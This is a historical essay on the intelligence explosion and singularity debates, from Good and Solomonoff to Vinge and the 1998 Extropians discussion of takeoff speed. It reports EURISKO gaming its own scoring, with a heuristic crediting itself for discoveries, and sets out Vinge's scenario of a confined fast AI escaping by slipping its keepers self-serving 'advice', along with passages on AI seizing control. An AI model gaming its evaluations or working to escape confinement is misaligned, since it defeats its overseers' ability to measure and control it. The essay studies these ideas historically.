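In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that passing the test was no longer a sensible goal, and that holding on to Turing's 1950 vision was "now actively harmful". They admired Turing and credited his paper with inspiring their field, and they found it ironic that the cognitive science he had tried to create would have to reject the research goal he had given it. In their view, a science of intelligence should explain what different kinds of minds have in common,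 whereas someone building a machine for the imitation game has to spend effort making it do arithmetic slowly and make plausible mistakes. They preferred machines that extend people's abilities to ones that pass for human.

The argument about goals is good, but the claim of harm is harder to support. According to Shieber, hardly any AI researchers had entered the Loebner contest, because they thought their time was better spent elsewhere. Any damage the test did was mainly to public expectations. Newspapers reported in headlines that a computer had fooled half a human panel at the 1991 event, and Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test.

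## From Good's intelligence explosion to Vinge's singularity, 1951–1993

The Turing test only covers whether a machine can match a person, but Turing was also curious about what would come next. In a 1951 lecture he said that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon outstrip people, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser dates the idea of a rapid machine takeover to this lecture. Turing reasoned that machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, but neither reason gives much idea of how quickly they would improve.

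The mathematician John von Neumann came closer to the idea of machines improving machines in a lecture he gave in 1948 and published in 1951. He concluded that there must be a minimum level of complexity below which automata can only build simpler automata, and above which they can copy themselves or build more complex ones. He was trying to explain why living things can reproduce without degenerating, when one might expect a machine to build only things simpler than itself, because it has to contain a full description of its product as well as the equipment for following that description. He was thinking about reproduction and evolution, and did not discuss how fast machines might improve.

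Von Neumann also seems to have been the first to use the word "singularity" about technological change. In a 1958 tribute, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". That one paraphrased sentence is weak evidence that von Neumann had a theory. Vinge (1993) quoted it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress rather than superhuman minds.

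### Good's argument

I. J. Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, he said that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He described the route in more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), an essay for a book of scientific speculations. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the ordinary baby. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

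Good used "explosive" to mean far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science. He expected subjects such as medicine to make major advances every month, and he guessed that this would happen in 1978.

The famous version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Most of that paper is about the brain. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, so he developed a theory of how groups of neurons might represent meaning. The argument about the explosion takes only a few sentences. With the missing steps filled in, it runs as follows:

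1. An ultraintelligent machine can, by definition, "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. **Designing better machines does not get harder faster than the designers improve.**
5. Building and testing each new machine does not take so long that it holds up the process.
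6. There will therefore be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

Good stated the first three premises and the conclusion, which he said would "unquestionably" follow. The third premise is a reasonable inference for at least one generation, because if people can design a machine better than themselves, a better designer should be able to go one step further. The conclusion depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Good never stated. Yudkowsky later called the quantity at issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

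Each machine could design a better one, as Good said, without capability growing indefinitely. Suppose the first machine is twice as capable as its human designers, the second is 50 per cent better than the first, the third is 25 per cent better than the second, and the gain keeps halving. No machine is ever five times as capable as the human designers. If the gain instead stays at 50 per cent after the first machine, the twelfth is more than 170 times as capable as they were.

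Good came closest to defending the premise in the 1962 essay, where he considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. A brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can be too large. But he thought human brains might have stopped growing for more mundane reasons. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise, and a bigger head would make people top-heavy. A machine doesn't have that limit on its size, and Good regarded it as "odds on" that there was no ceiling. This is a decent argument that much better minds are possible, but it doesn't show how hard each one would be to design. His remark about the baby Newton is more relevant, since it implies that intelligence is easy to improve around the human level. He offered no evidence for this, and improvements that came easily through evolution may still be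 hard to engineer.

An early objection came from the essay's editor, who wrote in a note at the end that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good AI would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, is dated, but the point also applies to designing minds.

By 1965 Good had become a little more cautious about dates, writing that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often quote this sentence without the condition. Good also wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early, so he did not mean the explosion as a reason to stop. Marvin Minsky made much the same prediction in 1966, saying that a rapid evolutionary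 process would begin once programs could genuinely improve themselves, but neither he nor Good tried to calculate how rapid it would be.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff had worked since the early 1950s on how machines could learn general rules from examples. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), he estimated the timing of milestones on the way to machines far more capable than people. He thought the first, a general theory of problem solving, could take 1 to 50 years, most likely 2 to 25. A machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and another that could read almost any English text, might follow five or ten years later. A machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics would take only a few more years.

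It would then take about ten years to build ten thousand copies, enough to match the whole community of computer scientists. The last milestone was a machine with many times that community's capacity, and he used a pair of equations to estimate how long that would take.

Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community. Then

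dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation describes money buying artificial researchers, who get cheaper as *x* rises. In the second, researchers make computing cheaper, and twice as many of them do it twice as fast. Computing power per dollar was doubling about every four years with only human researchers, so A = (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. Multiplying the second equation by Rx shows that Rx and Ac²/2 grow at the same rate, so they always differ by the same amount. That gives

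dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

A quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its square becomes infinite at a definite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point", whereas one whose growth rate is proportional to its size grows exponentially and stays finite at every date.

He reckoned that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand brains would cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving costs would bring this down to about $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on means that *R* is 0.1, and the equation gives this run:

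| Years from the start | Research capacity (human community = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 11.6 |
| 10.9 | more than 100 |
| 11.0 | infinite |

Solomonoff printed 11.11 years, but the small discrepancy doesn't affect the argument. The first tenfold increase takes nearly ten years and the next takes about one. A start in 2025 puts the infinity point in about 2036.

Spending has surprisingly little effect on the timing. Solomonoff found that spending ten times as much brings the infinity point forward to 4.62 years, and spending a tenth as much delays it only to 21.51 years. Once growth is under way, it depends mainly on the feedback.

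He didn't believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, and he settled for a growth factor of at least 100. He expected it to take about twenty years to get from one human-level machine to that point. In the later debate's terms this is a soft takeoff, although an observer who began measuring in the tenth year would call it a hard one.

The second equation contains the premise missing from Good's argument, that a given number of researchers will always take the same time to double computing power per dollar, however many times they have already doubled it. If each doubling instead takes twice as much research as the one before, the infinity point disappears, and at the same spending the research community settles into doubling about every five years. Solomonoff knew the original assumption was the weak point. Past progress had needed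 radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He foresaw enough new ones for several more orders of magnitude of improvement, but admitted that beyond that there was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

In his afterthoughts to the paper, he wrote that he might have underestimated the cost of brain-like hardware by a factor of 3 to 10, which would mean slower progress. But he now thought that a machine with *n* times the capacity would do much more than *n* times the science, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, whereas human scientists have to put everything into words. That would make the feedback stronger than in his equations. He had no measurements of this, and the number of researchers is a crude input, since people working on the same problem often duplicate each other's work.

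### EURISKO

The model assumes that machines will be able to do research on machines. Solomonoff reported that attempts at this had gone badly so far. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat had failed to get his program EURISKO to devise good heuristics for itself. EURISKO was still the closest anyone came in this period to testing Good's idea.

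Lenat wrote his earlier program, AM, to discover mathematics. It started with basic concepts from set theory and a large collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, for choosing what to investigate and rating how interesting the results were. AM made new concepts by changing small pieces of the programs that defined old ones, and so rediscovered the prime numbers. Then it stopped finding interesting results. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown recalled that AM seemed to have stalled because it could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Heuristics for sets, for instance, were not much help with numbers.

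The obvious remedy was to have the program study heuristics too. Lenat's *EURISKO* describes a program that did this in several domains. EURISKO stored each heuristic, like any other concept, as a record with many small parts, such as the conditions for using it, what it did, and how well it had worked. One heuristic could therefore inspect and change another. If a rule usually wasted time but occasionally produced something excellent, the program could try a narrower version that applied only in the promising cases. The program kept a ranked list of tasks, worked on the best one, and raised or lowered the scores of the heuristics involved.

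EURISKO's best-known success came in the war game Traveller. At the national championship in San Mateo, California, in July 1981, players had to design a fleet on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. The journalist George Johnson wrote in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that the rules filled hundreds of pages and a single ship involved some fifty design factors. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles between them and turned the winners' common features into new design rules. One rule was to choose values that were nearly, but not quite, extreme. The resulting fleet relied on slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. Other players thought it was ridiculous until it won.

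The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO's fleet won again. *Doug Lenat’s source code for AM and EURISKO*, a post about rediscovering the programs in public archives, describes EURISKO's subsequent retirement as "semi-voluntary".

Lenat helped the program win. He regularly went through its results, picked out ideas whose importance it had missed, and corrected faulty rules that the program would have taken far too long to fix itself. He gave about 60 per cent of the credit to himself and 40 per cent to EURISKO, and thought neither could have won alone. Traveller also suited the program unusually well. The rule book described the whole world of the game, so a simulated battle was as good as a real one and took almost no effort to run. There is no such easy and reliable way to test a design for a better mind.

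Self-modification also caused trouble. One heuristic EURISKO created reached nearly the highest possible score. Lenat found that the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. He eventually had to put part of the code where the program could not change it.

Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown came to think that the original diagnosis of AM had overlooked the importance of Lisp, the programming language in which AM wrote its concepts. Because Lisp has mathematical roots, a small random change to a definition often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics, while a small change to a complicated heuristic usually produces nonsense. Lenat had to design EURISKO's format by hand so that small changes to heuristics would be meaningful too, and a new domain required more such work.

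This is a good explanation of why the program stalled. Much of its power came from a human's choice of notation, and a system that kept inventing new kinds of concept would have to keep inventing notations to suit them, which EURISKO could not do. Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems*, an MIT working paper, that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines within reach, but no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared. Lenat turned to Cyc, an enormous hand-built collection of everyday knowledge that he had originally intended as a support for EURISKO.

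In the one well-known trial, the gains from self-improvement faded unless a person kept renewing them. This is only weak evidence against an explosion, because EURISKO was far below human level and had very little computing power, while Good's argument begins with a machine that is already a better designer than any person. The result is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to start the process with a simple program that can edit itself.

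### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a 2001 interview that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes under *Singularity*, he said he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short piece in the magazine *Omni*, which Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass through a change as hard to see into as the middle of a black hole, after which the world would be "far beyond our understanding". He had noticed this problem in writing fiction, where an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

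He made the full case at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge gave four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- People might build computers that were "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks might wake up, together with their users.
- Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

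Vinge called the approach through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was probably easier than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He had hoped it would also be safer, but by the end he was no longer sure, since amplified individuals might form a "rather sinister elite" with the competitive instincts of their ancestors.

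Vinge said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the last thirty years. Vinge based the dates mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants had agreed with Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Vinge expected the software to be tricky, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware was well beyond the human brain. This reasoning does support the dates, although a hardware trend is little help in predicting when anyone will know how to write the software.

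Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that progress would speed up. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection can test variations in the world. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals. Once such machines drive progress, he wrote, there seems to be no reason why they would not create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale".

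The analogy shows that a new way of solving problems can speed everything up enormously. But Vinge's argument also required each improvement to lead quickly to the next, and in support of this he said only that he saw no reason why it wouldn't. He likewise asserted that there was "little doubt" people could build something more intelligent soon after building a human equivalent. Asked to picture what would follow a month or two later, or a day or two, he admitted to having "only analogies". Critics pressed him on this in a 1998 online debate.

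Vinge argued more carefully for the claim that people could not keep such a mind confined. Eric Drexler had proposed using superhuman machines safely by confining them and inspecting their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. The prisoner could spend ten years planning an escape in about five minutes of the masters' time, and sooner or later the prisoner's "helpful advice" would include something that led to freedom. Vinge called a human-like mind running fast "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind, and speed alone might never produce one. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand dog-years might not arrive at a single human insight.

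Vinge also argued that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which bans it merely lets another develop it first. This argument rests on incentives, so it would hold for a slow change as well as a fast one.

Vinge was unusually willing to describe how he might be wrong. Roger Penrose or John Searle might be right that machines cannot have minds, or single neurons might do far more computing than most people thought, in which case the hardware of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude short. Performance curves would then level off in the early 2000s, because designers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing the next chips. Some computers would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably see this as a golden age,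 and also as the end of progress. In this scenario, design gets harder faster than the designers improve, so Good's missing premise fails, though Vinge described this only for hardware.

*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints the essay with comments Vinge added in 2003, in which he defined a hard takeoff as one lasting a few hundred hours and a soft one as taking decades or more. By then he had decided that the essay left out the strongest objection to its argument, which was that people might get all the hardware they needed and still be unable to organise it into a mind. He offered a half-joking law that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If that were true, each thousandfold increase in computing power would add only the same fixed amount to what software could do.

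## The Extropians debate how fast superintelligence would follow, 1996–1998

In his 1993 essay, Vinge asserted that superhuman machines would quickly build still better ones, but he gave little argument for why this would happen quickly. By September 1996, some of his readers on the Extropians list were trying to supply that argument, and others were trying to show that nobody had one.

### One workstation or the whole economy

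Dan Clemmensen, a list member who followed computer architecture and data communications, expected the first superintelligence to be a person working closely with a computer. That April he had described several routes in *Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996). He later thought the essay was lost, until another member reposted it in 2002. Clemmensen imagined an experimenter with a workstation and a lot of software, already trying to build a superintelligence. The experimenter and computer would immediately use any gain in ability to make further gains. Engineers had doubled computer power every eighteen months for thirty years, and he took this as evidence that improvements are easy to find.

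Anders Sandberg, a Swedish member, complained that people on the list pictured superintelligence appearing out of nowhere, typically when a workstation at MIT transcends overnight. He thought researchers would build subhuman minds first, then human-level ones, then better ones, and would learn about the dangers as they went. The first superintelligence would therefore exist alongside many other minds, including "armies of dog-sized beings".

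Hanson, then at Caltech, was more sceptical about the feedback itself. He asked why a superintelligence would understand itself any better than people understand themselves, and why understanding itself would lead to much improvement. The next day he added that companies would hire many more researchers if progress in computers depended strongly on their number, and would pay much more for brilliance if it depended strongly on their IQ. He thought there were plenty of good ideas, and that most of the expense lay in the "grunge work" of trying them out. He expected AI to raise the growth rate, but saw no reason to expect a sudden flash of growth.

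The hiring argument is flawed. A company stops hiring when the next researcher would cost more than he brings in, so it may stop only because researchers are expensive. That is weak evidence about a world in which anyone can copy a researcher onto another computer. The point about grunge work is better, because a clever idea doesn't make an experiment finish sooner, although an AI could presumably do much of the grunge work too.

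By May 1998 Clemmensen and Sandberg had names for their positions. Clemmensen called his own the "spike" and Sandberg's the "swell", and compared them on three points:

| | Spike | Swell |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | One person, or at most a few | Much of the research community, or all of society |
| How long it takes | Days or weeks | Perhaps a decade |
| Superintelligences afterwards | One | Probably many |

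Clemmensen thought the disagreement was about whether one technique for amplifying intelligence would be enough to find the next one quickly. On the swell view, a better interface between people and computers might make everybody somewhat cleverer, but each further problem would still need its own laboratory of specialists. He admitted that history favoured the swell, since movable type, the computer and the graphical interface had all amplified intelligence without setting off a spike. He replied that a spike can happen only once, so history is no guide. That is a fair reply, but it also means that history can't be used to support the spike.

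Clemmensen offered an analogy instead of a precedent. A supercooled liquid stays liquid below its freezing point until someone adds a seed crystal, and then it freezes all at once. In his analogy, the liquid was the spare computing power on the internet, and the crystal would be software that nobody had written yet. This explains how a sudden change could follow a long quiet period, but he had no way to measure whether the internet of 1998 was anywhere near such a state.

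### Recursive Moore's law

Yudkowsky gave the feedback argument its most memorable form in *Staring Into the Singularity*, a 1996 web essay. It starts from Moore's law, the long-running trend for computers to double in power every couple of years. Suppose that researchers of human ability need two years to double the speed of computers, and that AIs of the same ability, running on those computers, take over the work. After the first doubling the AIs think twice as fast, so their next two years of thought take one calendar year. The two years after that take six months. The total time is

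2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 years

and in those four years the number of doublings is infinite.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since the start | Speed (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3 years 6 months | 8 |
| 10th | 34 hours | 4 years less 34 hours | 1,024 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 4 years less 2 minutes | 1,048,576 |

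On a smooth curve through these points, speed grows at a rate proportional to its own square, as it did for Solomonoff's research community on its way to the infinity point. Yudkowsky seems to have reached much the same result without equations and with a different starting date. He expected computers to match human brains in about 2035 at the existing rate of progress. He called the projection pessimistic because it assumes that thought gets faster but not better.

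This calculation assumes that each doubling needs the same two years of thought. If each one instead needs *k* times as much thought as the one before, the total is 4/(2 − *k*) years as long as *k* is less than 2. The AIs' speed then becomes infinite after 8 years if *k* is 1.5, and after 40 years if *k* is 1.9. When *k* is exactly 2, the AIs' extra speed just offsets the extra difficulty, and their speed keeps doubling every two years. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last. A moderate rise in difficulty would therefore delay the runaway without preventing it, but nobody on the list had an estimate of *k*. The calculation also assumes that only thinking takes time, although somebody has to build and test each new chip.

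Hanson addressed the passage in September 1998, during a discussion of Vinge's ideas that he had organised on the list. He called the passage the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. He was unsure whose thinking was supposed to determine the pace, so he considered two possibilities.

If the pace of hardware progress depended on the thinking of all humanity, it should have risen with population. But the population had grown enormously for thousands of years with no improvement in computer hardware, and it had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in hardware doubling times. If only the people working on hardware counted, theLIKELY problem was the same, because their numbers had risen greatly over half a century and he didn't think doubling times had fallen in proportion, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that putting crowds of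 people to work on computers in 1700 would have helped much, or that twice as many researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

These are good objections to the idea that more thinking brings proportionally faster progress, but they don't fully apply to Yudkowsky's example, in which the same researchers think faster. A thousand people working in parallel duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. One team thinking a thousand times faster would avoid most of that, although its wait for chips from the factory would feel a thousand times longer.

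Damien Sullivan, who posted from Caltech, objected that the feedback loop already existed. Engineers use one generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, so the people behind Moore's law were not the "constant, unenhanced minds" of Yudkowsky's essay. Sullivan doubted that anyone could design a current chip in two years without using earlier ones. The loop had so far produced only exponential growth, and he saw no reason why it should become explosive. A defender could reply that people were the slow part of the loop, and that progress would accelerate when machines replaced them.

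Yudkowsky conceded that the sum was implausible as an actual scenario, and explained that he had meant it as an introduction to positive feedback, not a technical argument. He said nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still thought it worked as a minimum case, because anyone who accepts that the world might become unrecognisable in a billion years has to reckon with minds that can do a billion years of thinking very quickly. Once technology can improve intelligence, he argued, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone, and human history is no longer a guide. His concession was reasonable, but the sum had been the only part of his case with numbers.

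### Vinge's critics on speed

Hanson had grown tired of conversations about the singularity that wandered from one possibility to another. He thought people might get further if they examined one person's version of it. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) records that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and anyone could then join in on the Extropians list for two weeks from 6 September. Those who were invited but did not comment included Good, Minsky, Moravec, Drexler, and the economists Hal Varian and Brad DeLong. In *Singularity discussion has begun* (Hanson, 1998), he asked participants to make their claims clear before debating them, and to offer evidence instead of declaring their beliefs.

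Hanson began his own criticism of Vinge with an engineer who repeatedly tries to make itself 1 per cent smarter. If the task stays equally hard while the engineer gets faster at it, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. If the first step takes one month, the whole infinite series takes 101 months. Hanson argued that the task should get harder, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder".

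Hanson also argued from economics that a machine that makes calculation cheaper lowers the cost of some kinds of production once, so world output jumps once but need not grow any faster afterwards. He accepted that growth might speed up as the world economy got larger, but this had been happening for millennia, so it gave no reason to expect anything faster than the existing trend of acceleration. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), finished that June, did allow for fast growth. It modelled a world economy with two modes. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience to consume limits how much they invest. In the fast mode, only the world's wealth limits investment. Historical trends suggested to him that the switch to the fast mode might come in about a century and a half.

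Max More had no doubt that somebody would eventually build human-level AI, but he questioned the assumption that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not used it to make anybody much smarter. He argued that a single fast AI would have no great advantage over a large community of people who divide up the work, and that major improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

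Max More also disputed the assumption that the world would change within days or weeks of a superintelligence appearing. He expected any superintelligence to need money, experiments and other people's cooperation, and to work mostly at the pace of the organisations around it. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains became visible, because they had to reorganise first. He concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity."

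More's second argument is the better one, because an AI would need to build things and persuade people however clever it was. He made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and nanotechnology, meaning machinery that assembles products molecule by molecule. His first argument is weaker. Communities of people do make up for the slowness of individuals, but an AI could form a community by copying itself, and each member would also be fast. More considered this case and predicted "impressively swift improvements" without a discontinuity, which is much closer to Vinge's view than More's slogan suggests.

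Other commentators doubted that better hardware would bring greater intelligence. Alexander Chislenko, who designed models of software agents that trade with each other, supposed that people could already imitate the mind of a small insect. Forty years of hardware progress might give them a million times the speed and memory, but they would have only "a lot of very fast insects". He also noticed that people tend to extrapolate whatever is about to peak. They had done so with population, then energy, then space travel, and were now doing so with computing power. He and his son had once calculated when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, raised a similar doubt from physics, writing that a simple "resistive term" can always remove a singularity and that such terms always exist. Vinge agreed that nothing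 would become infinite.

In the open discussion, Hanson called timing the central issue. He said most people would accept that almost anything might happen within a billion years, but Vinge was proposing that it would happen within a few years. As far as Hanson could tell, Vinge was claiming, by analogy with evolution, that progress speeds up with the processors that drive it. Hanson objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computer processors had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on growth.

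Hal Finney suggested that there might be a threshold. The world's computers together still had much less power than its brains, so they contributed little, but on current trends they would dominate the total within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, humanity's ability to solve problems might grow thousands or millions of times over. Hanson thought this was a plausible way to think about growth, but he calculated that it gave a doubling time of perhaps two years and wasn't sure that this was fast enough to be what Vinge meant. The two sides could still agree on a lot, because an economy that doubled every two years would be transformed within a couple of decades.

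### Unknowable, dominant or merely unequal

Many of Vinge's critics were more bothered by his claim that things would be "completely unknowable" after the singularity, which he made in *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 interview with Kevin Kelly of *Wired*. Nick Bostrom thought people were using "singularity" for at least three separate ideas, which he called Verticality (extremely fast progress), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Any of them could be true without the others, and he saw no point in making Unpredictability part of the definition. If nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, people would have no reason to try to make it turn out well.

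Bostrom thought that much was predictable. A superintelligence would probably colonise space in a sphere expanding at a large fraction of the speed of light. It would also reshape the world according to its values, which would normally be those of its creators unless they made a serious mistake. He warned against expecting a sufficiently intelligent machine to rebel and adopt a worthier goal. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, except that it was hard to see why anyone would build it. His view on speed was closer to Vinge's than to Hanson's. He thought that researchers with enough hardware could produce a superintelligence in perhaps as little as a few years.

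Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, thought it far from certain that a superintelligence would become a "dominant AI", which he defined as one that seizes control of every area in which people care about being in charge. He argued that intelligence doesn't always bring a desire for power, and noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. He also argued that people and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth, since they mostly want different things from it. Vinge liked the bacteria comparison and agreed that superintelligences might prefer to live somewhere else, such as the surface of a neutron star, but he worried that second- and third-rate ones might stay behind. This is a serious problem for Nielsen's argument, because a single superintelligence with an interest in human territory could end the coexistence. Nielsen also pointed out that physics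 and computer science already set limits on any mind. For example, computer scientists had proved that some problems have no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer.

Hanson and Sullivan rejected Vinge's comparison between people and goldfish. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly, whereas people can, and have sciences of mind to help them. Sullivan thought a superhuman mind would differ from a person's as a large computer differs from a small one, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch. He had also argued on the list that the singularity had in a sense already happened, because a company can build a Boeing 747 even though no single person fully understands one. Finney argued instead that even creatures that understand nothing can make a few useful predictions about much cleverer ones, as butterflies do when they avoid people.

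Vinge kept his intuition but weakened the claim, now saying only that progress after the singularity would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He even thought that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. When Hanson asked him to rebuke fans who treated his word "unknowable" as a ban on further thought, Vinge replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans himself and that in a soft takeoff such speculation would be a matter of life and death.

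Sandberg wrote about a different problem, whether one group could pull far ahead of everyone else. New technology helps its first users get the next one early, which widens gaps, but trade, publication and imitation narrow them. He thought new products were spreading faster than before. Swedes still called the mobile phone *yuppie-nalle* (yuppie's teddy bear) because only the rich used to have one, but by 1998 much of the population did. Knowledge was also growing too large for a small team to master. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy in size.

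Sandberg then set out what a technology would need before its owner could dominate the world. No other technology could be able to stop it, not even a simple one such as hiding. The owner would have to be far enough ahead to detect and prevent every rival project, and willing to do so even at the risk of a desperate counterattack. The United States had not managed this with nuclear weapons. These conditions bear on whether a takeoff would be local, but they don't rule out a very fast one. Sandberg's evidence is also about technologies that take years to develop, and a lead of a few months matters much more if everything happens in a few months. Vinge's reply included a grim story in which two countries race to build a military superintelligence, spying on each other, until both take enormous risks in the final hours. He thought that this might be a real extinction event.

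The remaining commentators wrote more about the idea's appeal and its name than about how fast it would happen. David Brin, a science fiction writer, placed it in a long tradition of clever people hoping for transcendence, but said he believed in it anyway because the alternative was "too awful to accept". Damien Broderick, an Australian writer from whose 1997 book *The Spike* Clemmensen had taken his term, expected it around 2050 or perhaps as early as 2020, and worried that these dates would appeal to the superstitious. Peter McCluskey wanted a less apocalyptic name, such as "the transcendence". Mitchell Porter proposed listing the assumptions that separated one scenario from another and combining them in a large table, but near the end of the two weeks he announced that he had settled the main questions by flipping a coin.

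### Vinge places his bets

Vinge took little part in the open discussion. On 16 September Hanson forwarded a message from Vinge that sorted the possibilities into three. Either there would be no singularity, or there would be a hard takeoff, or there would be a soft one. He then ranked more specific scenarios from the most to the least probable, noting that this was foolish and recording the time to the second:

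1. A very hard takeoff through "fine-grained distribution", meaning huge numbers of small computers working together.
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, which he had ranked as easier than AI in 1993.
4. "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's idea of people and machines merging into a global organism, which Vinge expected to be a very gentle takeoff. He thought this as likely as intelligence amplification.

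The two most likely outcomes on this list are nearly opposites. The first four outcomes do not include a machine built in one laboratory, which is what Yudkowsky and most later writers on hard takeoff had in mind. However, Vinge did say elsewhere in the message that AI had a high chance of leading to a hard takeoff.

In his replies to the commentators, Vinge had already explained what would make him believe in the second scenario. He imagined an essayist in 2050 explaining why it had always been obvious that machines would never match people, and blaming the logarithmic law of software, which Vinge called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Vinge suggested watching how people built very large systems. If they kept engineering them step by step, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, the singularity was probably coming, and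 in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe as animals. He guessed well, since artificial neural networks, which people train rather than write by hand, began to take over the field about fourteen years later.

Vinge had less to say about speed. He told More that the transition would be "superfast" and referred him to the analogy with evolution, then added that a soft takeoff would be much safer and that he hoped for one. Hanson gave up after the message of 16 September, writing "O.K. Uncle". He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast but was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them. This is a little harsh, since Vinge kept calling his views intuitions and scenarios, but it is accurate about his argument for speed.

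### Breakthroughs and bottlenecks

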